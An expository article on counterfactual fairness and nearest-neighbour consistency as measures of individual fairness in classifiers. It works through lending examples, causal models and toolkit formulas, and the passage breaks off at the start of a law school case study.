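# Counterfactual Fairness and Consistency as Measures of Individual Fairness

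## Individual fairness and the causal language it needs

Counterfactual fairness and consistency measure how fairly a classifier treats individuals. A classifier is a program that takes a person's record and returns a decision or a score. Lenders, insurers, employers and police forces use classifiers to choose whom to approve, charge, hire or watch. Both measures are based on the principle of individual fairness, that people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. Consistency is a statistic computed from a table of records. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the people whose records are nearest to theirs. Counterfactual fairness compares a person's prediction with the one they would have got had their race, sex or other protected attribute been different, and determining that other prediction requires a causal model. Tang, Zhang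 and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, classify both counterfactual fairness and the similarity principle as individual-level notions, the first causal and the second based on association between variables.

### A lender and a group criterion

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: a feature X, here a credit score from 0 to 10, and a protected attribute A, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not unfairly depend. To keep the arithmetic simple, A is either 0 or 1, and X is a single number, though a real record would hold dozens. The lender wants to know Y, whether the applicant will repay, but cannot see it yet, so a classifier uses X and A to make a prediction, Ŷ. This may be a decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) or a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the applicant's chance of approval.

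An obvious safeguard is to withhold A from the classifier. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, note the trouble with it, which is that X can carry much of the same information. A postcode may reveal ethnicity fairly well. Many criteria therefore look at the results instead, and the simplest of them is demographic parity, equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

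P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Under parity, if 40 per cent of applicants with A = 0 get a loan, 40 per cent of those with A = 1 must get one too. Parity doesn't specify who within each group gets the money, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) shows how a lender could abuse this. The lender could approve the 40 per cent of one group most likely to repay and the 40 per cent of the other group least likely to, then cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to the second group. The paper calls this the self-fulfilling prophecy. It also mentions a variant in hiring, where firms that expect to be audited interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

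Where repayment rates differ between groups, a classifier that predicted every repayment correctly would fail demographic parity, and Tang and colleagues find it hard to see why a fairness criterion should rule it out. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that a lender may be able to reach parity only by treating very similar applicants differently because of A, which the law sometimes prohibits.

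### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork and colleagues proposed to compare people in pairs. Their framework starts from a distance d(i, j) between any two people i and j, small when the two are alike for the task at hand and large when they are not. The task matters: two applicants may be close as borrowers and far apart as violinists. The classifier must then satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which in the form that Tang and colleagues give, with a constant L, requires for every pair

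|Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)| ≤ L · d(i, j)

Two people's predictions may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the people. The original version sets L to 1 and applies to probability distributions over outcomes. When there are only two outcomes, the gap between distributions reduces to the gap between the two people's chances of approval.

Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their credit scores, and the lender sets the chance of approval at X/10, where X is the applicant's score. Applicants with scores of 5 and 6 get chances of 0.5 and 0.6. The distance between them is 1 and their chances differ by 0.1. The same ratio holds for every other pair, so the rule meets the condition with L = 0.1.

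Now suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 5 or more. Applicants at 4.99 and 5.00 are 0.01 apart and their decisions differ by 1, so L must be at least 100. For 4.9999 and 5.00 it must be at least 10,000, and no finite constant covers all such pairs. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that with continuous features, any yes/no rule that does not treat everybody alike gives different decisions to some people who are arbitrarily close together. If scores are whole numbers, different scores are at least 1 apart, so the threshold satisfies the condition with L = 1, but so does every other rule that treats equal scores equally.

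This is why Dwork and colleagues work with randomised decisions. A decision has to jump from rejection to approval, but the chance of approval can rise gradually. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in the lecture slides *Approaches to Fair Classification*, describe this as a random mapping that "blends people with the crowd". Randomisation meets the Lipschitz condition only if the chance does rise gradually. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines lending rules that give everyone between two thresholds the same fixed chance of a loan. Under such a rule, a higher credit score helps only when it crosses a threshold, although applicants suppose that it always helps. The chance jumps at each threshold, so the Lipschitz condition fails again. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) finds something similar where applicants can spend resources to change their result.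 A fixed threshold can break the corresponding condition for every constant, while a random threshold with a suitable distribution can meet it.

People with similar chances of approval can still receive different decisions. If the lender draws a separate lot for each applicant, two people with chances of 0.5 and 0.6 get different decisions half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). So do two people with identical chances of 0.5. Wu and colleagues show that giving each record its own pseudo-random cut-off in this way can be almost as unfair to similar pairs as tossing a coin for everyone. A single random cut-off for the whole pool does better. If the lender draws one number between 0 and 10 and approves everybody who scores at least that much, the applicants at 5 and 6 get different decisions only when the number falls between their scores, which happens one time in ten. However, total lending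 then varies more from one draw to the next. Any lender who makes a new draw for each application may also refuse someone on Tuesday whom it would have approved on Monday, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

A lender can meet the condition under any distance by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, but this is a poor way to lend. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a constraint and let the lender minimise its losses among the classifiers that satisfy it. The lender can solve this problem with a standard linear program.

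The Lipschitz condition also does not guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues imagine a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population, and a distance based on credit scores that splits everyone into two tight clusters far apart. Nine tenths of the protected group, and an equal number of other people, fall in the low-scoring cluster. If a lender advertises better terms only to the high-scoring cluster, it treats close pairs identically and satisfies the condition, but 10 per cent of the protected group and 90 per cent of everyone else see the better offer. A hostile lender could also show the low-scoring cluster an advertisement meant to drive people away, which would lose it most of the protected group and few of its other customers. The condition guarantees approximate parity only when shifting people over short distances could turn one group's distribution into the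 other's.

Individual fairness therefore depends almost entirely on the distance. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to set it publicly and leave it open to revision, and they cited credit scores as a distance that lenders already use. Loftus and colleagues reply that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair distance, and that a distance free of discrimination is hard to find because so many features vary with race or sex. An example in *Fairness Through Awareness* supports this objection. In one group the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. An employer who looks for talent among finance students, ignoring group membership, picks the wrong people from the first group. A feature distance, computed from recorded features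 such as field of study or test score, would be misleading in the same way, because finance students from both groups would count as similar. Dwork and colleagues knew this, which is partly why their title includes the word "awareness". They also discuss adjusting the distance where unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other.

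To decide how large such an adjustment should be, we need some account of how group membership came to affect the record.

### Counterfactuals from a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background variables. In the notation that Kusner and colleagues take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the model has three parts: the background variables U, the observed variables V (here A and X), and the functions F that link them. One equation will do for the lender:

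X = U + 3A

Members of the group with A = 1 score three points higher than they otherwise would, perhaps because earlier lenders gave them credit more readily, which let them build longer credit histories. U stands for everything else that affects the score, such as how promptly the applicant pays bills. The equals sign here means that A and U cause X, so changing A changes X, but changing X, for example by mistyping it, would not change anyone's race.

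An applicant arrives with A = 1 and a score of 5. What would the score have been had A been 0? Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the record. Since 5 = U + 3, this applicant has U = 2.
2. Action: change the attribute. Set A to 0, whatever its causes would have made it, and leave U at 2.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A. The score becomes 2 + 0 = 2.

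The record with A = 0 and X = 2 is the applicant's counterfactual twin, the record this person would have had, according to the causal model, if their protected attribute had been different. Both records describe the same person because they share the same values of U, the background variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, treat each setting of the background variables as representing one individual, because a person's distinguishing traits together determine the value of every variable in the model. Kusner and colleagues draw the two worlds as a single diagram, a twin network, in which the same background variables feed into both the actual and the hypothetical record.

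People tend to skip the first step, abduction. Suppose U is spread evenly between 1 and 7 across the population, with an average of 4. Our applicant scored 5 with a three-point advantage, so the applicant's U is 2, and the twin's score is also 2. Someone who skipped abduction might instead answer 4, the average score if A were set to 0 for everybody, which ignores the evidence that this applicant's U is low. Often the evidence doesn't determine U exactly. If the lender knew only that the applicant with A = 1 had scored between 4 and 6, U could lie anywhere from 1 to 3, and so could the twin's score. In general, abduction yields a probability distribution over U, and the later steps turn it into a distribution over twins.

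Setting A to the value it already has changes nothing, so the applicant keeps the score of 5. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call this the consistency rule. It is unrelated to consistency as a measure of fairness.

The twin's score depends on the equation, which data cannot fully check. Loftus and colleagues make this point in general terms, and the lender's case illustrates it. A rival model could keep X = U for people with A = 0 but set X = 11 − U for people with A = 1, so that a higher U raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other. With U spread evenly between 1 and 7, both models give evenly spread scores from 1 to 7 when A = 0 and from 4 to 10 when A = 1. Neither a survey nor an experiment that assigned A at random could distinguish the models. Yet under the rival model, the applicant with A = 1 and X = 5 has U = 6, so their twin scores 6 instead of 2. The rival model looks far-fetched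 as an account of credit, but rejecting it requires a judgement about how credit works, which somebody has to make before computing any twin.

Consistency measures whether people with similar records get similar decisions. Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a person would have got the same decision had their protected attribute been different. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as counting an individual as similar to their counterfactual self. The two measures therefore use different comparisons. For the applicant with A = 1 and X = 5, consistency might use a real customer with A = 0 who also scores 5. By the lender's equation, that customer has U = 5 and so differs from the applicant in everything U stands for. Counterfactual fairness uses a hypothetical twin with A = 0, the applicant's own U and a score of 2.

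Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate the difference with a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard home, spends an hour in traffic and wishes he had taken the freeway. He could ask another driver how long the freeway took that evening, but that driver may have different driving habits, so the answer would only approximate how long the first driver would have taken. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell accept that another driver's time may sometimes be good enough to estimate a counterfactual, but not to define one.

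## Consistency as agreement with nearest neighbours

The Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people, and one bad pair is enough to break it. Consistency is less strict because it compares each person only with their k nearest neighbours, the k people whose records are closest to theirs, and averages the results over everyone. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced the score in *Learning Fair Representations* to help test their own method. Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel worked on both that paper and the earlier *Fairness Through Awareness*. *Learning Fair Representations* describes the need for a ready-made fair distance as the most challenging aspect of the earlier framework. Consistency avoids that difficulty by measuring distance in the recorded features.

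### The formula and a misprint

The method that Zemel and colleagues tested replaces each record with a list of probabilities, one for each prototype. A prototype is an artificial record that represents a cluster of real ones and has a score between 0 and 1. A person's prediction is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by that person's probabilities. Training balances three aims: the average probability for each prototype should be the same in both groups, the prototypes should preserve as much of the original record as possible, and the predictions should be accurate.

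Zemel and colleagues compared this method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a penalty on bias, and naive Bayes classifiers trained on labels altered to equalise the groups. They used three datasets. The German dataset covers 1,000 bank customers labelled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute. Adult covers 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000, with gender protected. Health covers 147,473 patients, and the task is to predict whether each will spend any days in hospital in a given year, with age over 65 protected. For each method, the team chose the version with the smallest difference between the two groups' average predictions, then measured its consistency. Their own method scored highest on all three datasets, and they suggest this is probably because its training rewards preserving information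 about each record. They selected none of the models for consistency, so the result doesn't show how consistent the other methods could have been.

Their equation for the score, in the notation used so far, is

1 − (1/Nk) Σᵢ |Ŷ(i) − Σⱼ Ŷ(j)|

where i runs over all N people and j over the k nearest neighbours of i. This cannot be what they meant. Suppose k is 5 and the lender approves everyone, so that every prediction is 1. Each person's five neighbours have predictions that add up to 5, the gap is |1 − 5| = 4, and dividing by k gives 0.8. The score is therefore 0.2, although the lender has treated everybody alike and the paper takes values close to one as the sign of similar treatment. A lender who refused everyone would score 1. Stranger still, an approved applicant would count as perfectly consistent if the lender had approved exactly one of their five neighbours.

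The equation adds up the neighbours' predictions where it should average them. Moving the division by k inside the bars repairs it:

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ |Ŷ(i) − (1/k) Σⱼ Ŷ(j)|

Approving everyone now scores 1, as does refusing everyone. For yes/no decisions, one minus the gap between a person's decision and their neighbours' mean is the share of neighbours who got the same decision as that person. We can call this share the person's own consistency. If the lender approves an applicant and three of their five neighbours, the neighbours' mean is 0.6, the gap is 0.4, and the applicant's own consistency is 0.6.

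The misprint spread to the documentation of AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, where it remained in release 0.3.0. Later documentation gives the corrected formula. The code was already correct in release 0.2.3, where the faulty formula appears in the comments directly above a line that takes the neighbours' mean. The error therefore doesn't affect the toolkit's scores, but anyone who programmed the equation straight from the 2013 paper would have got different ones.

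### Who counts as a neighbour

The same source code settles a question that the formula leaves open, whether people count as their own neighbours. The program builds an index of all the records and then looks up each of those records in it. The nearest record to any person is their own, at distance zero, so with the default of five neighbours everyone has themselves and four other people. The Python package fairdo deals with this by requesting one neighbour more than it needs and discarding the first. (If two people have identical records, the first may be the other person, and then the package discards a real neighbour.)

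Counting people among their own nearest neighbours raises the consistency score, because each person's prediction always matches itself. If one of the five neighbours is the person being compared, the gap between their prediction and the neighbours' average is four fifths of what it would be with the other four alone. An applicant whom the lender refused while approving the other four has a gap of 0.8 instead of 1, and a classifier that would score 0.80 without self-counting scores 0.84. If the number of neighbours is set to one, each person is compared only with themselves, so every classifier gets a perfect score.

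Whether the protected attribute A enters the distance matters more. The old AIF360 code computes distances from all the feature columns in the dataset, and the newer function uses whatever table the user supplies, so both include A if it is among the columns. In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) leave out protected attributes when they look for neighbours, arguing that these attributes should play no role in the outcome.

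Suppose a lender approves people with A = 1 who score at least 4 and people with A = 0 who score at least 7, and that the two groups are equally common at every score. Without A in the distance, an applicant who scores 5.5 has about as many neighbours from the other group as from their own. About half the neighbours therefore got the opposite decision, and the gap between the applicant's decision and the neighbours' average is about 0.5. With A in the distance, a difference of group counts as much as one point of credit score. If the pool contains hundreds of applicants at each score, all five neighbours will come from the applicant's own group, and the gap falls to zero. The lender could then have a consistency close to 1 despite applying two standards. Including A makes consistency measure how evenly the lender treats people within each group.

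Lahoti and colleagues left A out of the distance and found that withholding A from the classifier too improved consistency. They attributed the considerable inconsistency that remained to other features correlated with A.

### The pairwise version

Lahoti and colleagues remark in a footnote that they are fixing "a minor bug in the formula", but their version also changes what the score measures:

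1 − (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)|

Here the measure takes the gap with each neighbour and then averages the gaps. For yes/no decisions, averaging the neighbours' decisions first gives the same result. If the lender approved an applicant and a share p of the neighbours, the neighbours' mean is p, and its gap from the applicant's 1 is 1 − p. The individual gaps are 0 for the approved neighbours and 1 for the rest, so they also average 1 − p.

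For scores the two versions can differ a great deal. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, work through several small cases, all with a person whose own score is 0.5:

| Neighbours' scores | Gap from the mean | Average pairwise gap | Largest pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
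| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

When the neighbours' predictions all lie on the same side of the person's own prediction, the average pairwise gap equals the gap from the neighbours' mean. When they lie on both sides, the differences partly cancel in the mean, so the gap from the mean is smaller. The pairwise version of consistency therefore never gives a higher score than the version based on the mean.

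Which version suits a lender depends on the complaint it wants to detect. An applicant with a 0.5 chance of a loan, whose neighbours have chances of 0 and 1, is in line with the neighbourhood as a whole, and the gap from the mean reflects that. But this applicant could fairly object that someone almost identical is certain of a loan. Lahoti and colleagues had good reason to prefer comparing pairs, since they also wanted to assess rankings. On the German job site Xing, a search for "Brand Strategist" gave a top ten that passed a test of gender balance, yet two people with very similar qualifications appeared at ranks 5 and 30.

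The two versions have the same name. The fairdo package computes the pairwise version and cites Zemel and colleagues for the definition, so its result for a set of scores may differ from AIF360's even when both use the same neighbours.

### From the Lipschitz condition to consistency

Zhao and Ng prove that a local form of the Lipschitz condition limits how inconsistent any one person's prediction can be. They define neighbours by a radius τ instead of a fixed number k, and they give each neighbour a weight, larger for closer people, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that any two people within τ of each other have predictions that differ by at most L times the distance between them. Then every person's gap is at most Lτ (cτ in their notation). The proof takes one line:

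|Ŷ(i) − Σⱼ wⱼ Ŷ(j)| ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)| ≤ Lτ

Because the weights wⱼ add up to 1, the gap on the left is the size of a weighted average of differences. That can't exceed the weighted average of their sizes, which is the pairwise gap in the middle. Each difference is at most L times a distance, and no distance in the neighbourhood exceeds τ. The argument also works for k nearest neighbours if we replace τ with the distance to the furthest of them.

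A lender who sets the chance of approval at a tenth of the credit score meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.1. If neighbours are people whose scores are within one point of each other, their chances of approval differ by at most 0.1, so consistency is at least 0.9.

The converse fails because differences can cancel in the mean. Take three applicants with credit scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and chances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle applicant's chance equals the mean of the other two, but the pairwise condition holds only if L is at least 5. Zhao and Ng present their measure as a deliberate relaxation of that condition, meant to identify people whose predictions are unusual for their neighbourhood, and they report average pairwise differences alongside it.

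However, cancellation cannot close the gap for every applicant. The applicant with the highest chance in the pool has no higher neighbours to offset lower ones, so their gap is zero only if all their neighbours have the same chance. Those neighbours then also have the highest chance, so the same holds for their neighbours. If chains of neighbours lead from every applicant to every other, a perfect score requires identical predictions for the whole pool.

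For yes/no decisions, a rule can violate the Lipschitz condition and still have nearly perfect consistency. Any rule with a threshold must give opposite decisions to some very similar people, so with continuous features no constant L satisfies the condition. But these people may be few, and consistency is an average. Suppose 1,000 applicants have credit scores spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 10, the lender approves those who score 5 or more, and k is 10, not counting the applicants themselves. Away from the ends of the range, an applicant's neighbours are the five people just above and the five just below, so only the five applicants closest to the threshold on each side have any neighbour with a different decision. The closest has five such neighbours out of ten, which makes a gap of 0.5 between the applicant's decision and the neighbours' average. The next has four and a gap of 0.4, and so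 on down to 0.1. The gaps on the two sides add up to 3, and dividing by 1,000 gives a consistency of 0.997, while L must be at least 100. If 100,000 evenly spaced applicants fill the same range, the gaps still add up to 3, so consistency rises to 0.99997, while the smallest possible L rises to 10,000.

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* criticises lending rules that give everyone between two thresholds the same fixed chance of a loan. These rules would score well on consistency for the same reason, since only applicants close to a threshold can have a different chance from their nearest neighbours.

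The choice between scores and decisions also affects who appears to be treated inconsistently. With a cut-off of 0.5, applicants with predicted chances of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions, while those with 0.51 and 0.99 get the same one. When Zhao and Ng ranked people by their gap in scores and again by their gap in decisions, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.29 on Adult and close to zero on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend. They explain cases where scores are similar but decisions differ by predictions near the cut-off. This doesn't fit one of their own examples, an Adult record with a predicted chance of 0.04, far from any ordinary cut-off. Its decision differed from those of all five nearest neighbours, even though its gap in scores was among the smallest in the data. A likelier reason is that the gap in scores was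 calculated from everyone within the radius τ, a much larger group than five.

### People behind the average

A consistency score of 0.9 may mean that everyone disagrees slightly with their neighbours or that a few people disagree with nearly all of theirs. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu raise this concern in *Beyond Consistency* (2025), where they also object that the score depends heavily on the choice of distance. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo cite the concern in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) but still use consistency for its simplicity, and they urge users to understand its pitfalls.

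Waller and colleagues propose two further figures, for which Zhao and Ng give the formulas. Both start from each person's own consistency and a threshold δ, for example 0.5. The Proportional Consistency Score (PCS) is the share of people whose own consistency is at least δ. The Balanced Conditioned Consistency (BCC) adds up the own consistency of those people only and divides by the whole population, so that everyone below δ counts as zero. Here are three imaginary lenders, each with 1,000 applicants, k = 5 and δ = 0.5:

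| Lender | Applicants' own consistency | Mean | PCS | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 at 1.0, 500 at 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Q | 875 at 1.0, 125 at 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| R | 900 at 1.0, 100 at 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All three lenders have the same mean. PCS separates lender P, who treats no applicant very differently from their nearest neighbours, from the other two. BCC alone does not, because it is 0.90 for both P and R. BCC is more useful alongside PCS. For example, if every applicant's own consistency were 0.6, PCS would be a perfect 1, but BCC would be only 0.6.

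Neither figure shows much wrong with a simple threshold. In the example with 1,000 evenly spaced applicants, even the person nearest the threshold gets the same prediction as half their neighbours, so PCS is 1. A stricter δ would reveal more inconsistency. Zhao and Ng calculate the share of people whose gap exceeds a tolerance, using tolerances as small as 0.001. For the same neighbours and predictions, this share equals one minus PCS with δ set to one minus the tolerance. They can also train a classifier to prioritise reducing the largest gaps over the average gap.

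All these figures give the same weight to a refused applicant among approved neighbours as to an approved applicant among refused ones, though only the refused applicant has much reason to complain. They also don't show who the badly treated people are. Lender Q's 125 could be spread across the population, or they could all be refused applicants from one group. The obvious remedy is to report the gaps separately by group and by decision. In related work, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, adapt scores of individual unfairness to measure how harm is distributed between subgroups. They also keep the evidence for each person so that it might help someone seek a different decision or be used in a legal process.

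### Choices that move the score

An auditor who computes consistency has to choose k, a scale for each feature and a pool of people to compare. Each choice can change the result even if the predictions stay the same.

A larger k brings in people further away, who are more likely to have received a different decision. With 100 neighbours instead of 10, the consistency of the lender with 1,000 evenly spaced applicants drops from 0.997 to 0.9745. Real data have many features, which tends to put more people near a boundary, and scores on such data are lower even when k is small. A classifier that Zhao and Ng trained on Adult without any fairness penalty scored 0.893 with five neighbours, 0.876 with ten and 0.866 with fifteen. Its PCS rose from 0.914 to 0.921 and then fell to 0.903. The rise at ten is probably because, with δ at 0.5, a person needs only five neighbours in ten to agree, compared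 with three in five or eight in fifteen.

A feature measured in large numbers dominates the distance. Suppose the lender also records income. Ana has a credit score of 5 and earns £30,000, Ben has the same score and earns £31,000, and Cleo has a score of 1 and earns £30,010. On the raw numbers, Cleo is about 11 units from Ana and Ben is 1,000 units away, so Cleo is the nearer neighbour. Most researchers therefore divide each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 2 points for credit scores and £10,000 for incomes, Ben is 0.1 from Ana and Cleo is 2. The consistency functions in AIF360 and fairdo use the columns as supplied, without rescaling them.

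Standardising can give rare categories too much weight. A yes/no column that is 1 for one person in a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1. After scaling, two people who differ on it are ten units apart, as far as two people whose incomes differ by £100,000. Choosing a scale therefore means judging which differences between borrowers matter, the same judgement that Dwork and colleagues wanted a regulator to make in public.

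Some people have no similar neighbours. If an auditor uses the k nearest, an unusual applicant still gets k neighbours, however dissimilar, and any disagreement with them counts against the classifier. If the auditor uses a radius, as Zhao and Ng do, an isolated person is compared only with themselves, so their gap is zero. Zhao and Ng warn against reading this as fairness, and they report how many people have at least one neighbour other than themselves. On Adult, 1.5 per cent had none, but on WHAS, a small set of medical survival data, a quarter or slightly more had none. A wider radius isolates fewer people but includes less similar neighbours. On Adult, the share of training records with no neighbours fell from 2.9 to 0.4 per cent as the share of all pairs that counted as neighbours rose from 5 to 25 per cent.

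Consistency also depends on the pool searched for neighbours. Zemel and colleagues searched their full set of examples to find the closest neighbours available, while Zhao and Ng searched only the test data. Adding people to the pool or removing them can change a person's neighbours and therefore that person's gap, so Zhao and Ng recommend a fixed reference population for assessing applicants who arrive one at a time. The size of the pool also affects the score. If only 100 evenly spaced applicants had come to the lender with the threshold at 5, the gaps would still have added up to 3, and consistency would have been 0.97 instead of 0.997. With a fixed k, a higher score on Adult than on German may therefore be partly due to Adult's roughly 44,000 extra records.

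Even after these choices are made, small errors in the records can change who is nearest to whom. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, works out how much error an audit can tolerate when the predictions stay fixed. The tolerance depends on each person's separation margin, which is the distance to the nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to the furthest neighbour. If every record moves by at most ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. The margin is the difference between two such distances, so it shrinks by at most 4ε. A person whose margin exceeds 4ε therefore keeps the same neighbours and the same gap.

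This guarantee can be very narrow. Among the 1,000 evenly spaced applicants, the furthest of ten neighbours is typically 0.05 points away and the nearest non-neighbour 0.06. With a margin of 0.01, the guarantee covers only errors below 0.0025 points. But losing a neighbour often does no harm. Maity also shows that, for the pairwise version of consistency, each neighbour who leaves or joins changes a person's score by at most 1/k. Far from the threshold, the score doesn't change at all, because the newcomers got the same decision as the people they replaced.

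Maity defines audit volatility as the average change in people's scores over repeated random errors. He measured it for logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, with ten neighbours and 30 trials for each setting. Volatility stayed well below the theoretical limit in every case. The proof guarantees only that it stays below the limit, so the size of the margin suggests that small errors are less of a threat than the worst case implies. People in COMPAS lost many more neighbours than people in Adult or the bank data, so an audit of COMPAS deserves more caution.

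Maity lists normalisation and other preprocessing among the causes of changed neighbours, but the experiments added small random errors to data that were already standardised. Rescaling a feature can move records much further than those errors do. Ana's nearest neighbour changed from Cleo to Ben without any error in the data, and no bound for small ε covers such a change. An auditor's only option is to recompute consistency under each defensible scaling and report the range.

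## Counterfactual fairness as sameness across hypothetical worlds

Where consistency uses neighbours, counterfactual fairness uses the counterfactual twin. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take,

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷₐ(U) is the prediction for someone with background variables U when we set A to a, and Ŷₐ′(U) is the prediction for the same person when we set A to a′. On both sides, the evidence after the bar is the person's actual record. The left side uses the actual prediction, since A already has the value a, and the right side uses the prediction for the twin. Both sides are probabilities because the record may leave U uncertain and the lender may decide partly at random.

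In the lender's model, X = U + 3A, so the applicant with A = 1 and a score of 5 has U = 2. The applicant's twin has the same U but A = 0, and so scores 2. A lender who approves scores of 5 or more accepts the applicant and refuses the twin, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. If the lender instead approves everyone for whom X − 3A is at least 2, both get the loan, and every other applicant also gets the same decision as their twin. Approving everybody satisfies both counterfactual fairness and consistency.

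A small change to the formula can change which classifiers pass. Duong, Li and Xu's *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) has A = a′ after the second conditioning bar. The right-hand side then describes people who actually belong to the other group and have the same features x. Any classifier that ignores A would pass, including the lender's cut-off at 5.

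Kusner and colleagues also considered a weaker condition, under which the overall approval rate must be the same whether we set A to 0 or 1 for everybody. They rejected it because it constrains only an average. A lender could meet it while discriminating strongly against half the applicants and in favour of the other half.

### Predictors built from what A does not cause

The simplest way to make a predictor counterfactually fair is to use only variables that A does not cause, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that this always works (their Lemma 1). If A does not cause a variable W, the equation for W contains only background variables and other variables that A does not cause. For a fixed value of U, setting A to a′ leaves all of these unchanged, so W has the same value in both worlds, and so does any function of such variables. This holds for every value of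 U, so it holds no matter how likely each value is given the record.

The converse fails because a fair predictor can also use variables that A causes, as long as the effects cancel. The lender's X − 3A uses both A and X, but it always equals U. Or suppose two agencies score each applicant, with X₁ = U₁ + 3A and X₂ = U₂ + 3A. A affects both scores, but the difference between them is U₁ − U₂, which is the same for the applicant and their twin. Such cancellation is easily broken. If A added only two points to the second score, the difference would change by one point between an applicant and their twin.

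The lemma covers U as well as the observed features, but the lender never observes U and has to calculate it as X − 3A. If the true advantage is 2.5 points instead of 3, the lender underestimates U by half a point for everyone with A = 1, so the rule depends on A.

### Why deleting race from the inputs is not enough

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer that wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars, X. People of one race, A, like red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively. In the linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. As a numerical example, let α, β and γ equal 1, let U have a variance of 1, and let the two races be equally common, so that A has a variance of 1/4. X is then best read as how strongly a driver prefers red.

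An insurer that leaves out race and fits a least-squares line to X alone gets a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 raises X by 1 and the predicted accident rate by 0.8, although the driver's aggressiveness hasn't changed. If the insurer includes race, the regression gives X − A, which equals U. The insurer needs race in the formula to subtract its influence on the choice of car.

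Adding race works here only because race has no effect on accidents. If the outcome were Y = U + ηA, a regression on X and A would reproduce U + ηA, and the prediction would change by η with the driver's race. Kusner and colleagues describe a university where discrimination affects students' grades and their success after graduation. They also describe a city that predicts arrests by neighbourhood, where segregated housing ties location to race and heavier policing produces more arrests. In both cases the analyst has to estimate U first, then predict from it without A.

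### Three levels of assumption and a learning algorithm

Analysts can use more information if they are willing to assume more. At level 1, they use only observed features that A does not cause. This requires knowing the causal order of the variables, but no equations. Few recorded features qualify when A is race or sex, and the lender has none. At level 2, they assume there are hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some random variation. At level 3, they treat each feature as a fixed function of its causes plus an error term, as in X = U + 3A, and use the error terms as inputs.

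Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model and a set of past records. For the lender it would work as follows:

1. For each past customer, draw several values of U from the distribution that the causal model gives for that customer's record.
2. Copy the record once for each value drawn.
3. Train a predictor of repayment on all the copies, using as inputs only the drawn values of U and any features that A does not cause.
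4. For a new applicant, work out the distribution of U from their record and average the predictions over it.

The first step ignores whether the customer repaid, because the lender won't have that information about new applicants.

Newer methods change what stays fixed between the two worlds. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) recovers a summary V of the person from the record, then draws new features for someone with the same V in the other group, because luck, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, need not repeat in the other world. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same V, which an analyst can enforce by adjusting the outputs of an existing predictor. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual fairness to systems that make a series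 of decisions and learn from the results.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score, with race and sex as protected attributes. The team believed that race and sex influence both inputs, so neither input could be used at level 1.

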